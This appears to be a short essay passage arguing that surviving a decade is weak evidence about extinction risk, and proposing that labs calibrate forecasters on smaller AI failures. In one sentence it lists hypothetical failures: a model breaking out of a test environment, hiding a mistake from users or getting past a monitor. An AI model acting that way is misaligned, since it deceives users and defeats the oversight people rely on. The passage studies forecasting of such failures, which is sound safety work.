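Waiting to see who is right about extinction doesn't help much either, because survival would be weak evidence and nobody would be left to learn from extinction. Suppose one expert puts the risk over the next decade at 10%, another puts it at 0.01%, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, the observer should still give the first expert a 47% chance of having been right, because that expert also put the chance of survival at 90%.

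Forecasts of smaller failures would be a better test. Before each new model, a lab could ask its researchers and a group of outside experts how likely the model is to break out of a test environment, hide a mistake from its users or get past a monitor. The answers would be known within months, and the questions cover both how capable AI is and whether people can control it. If lab researchers consistently forecast such failures better than outsiders do, that would be a good reason to give more weight to their judgement about larger failures.
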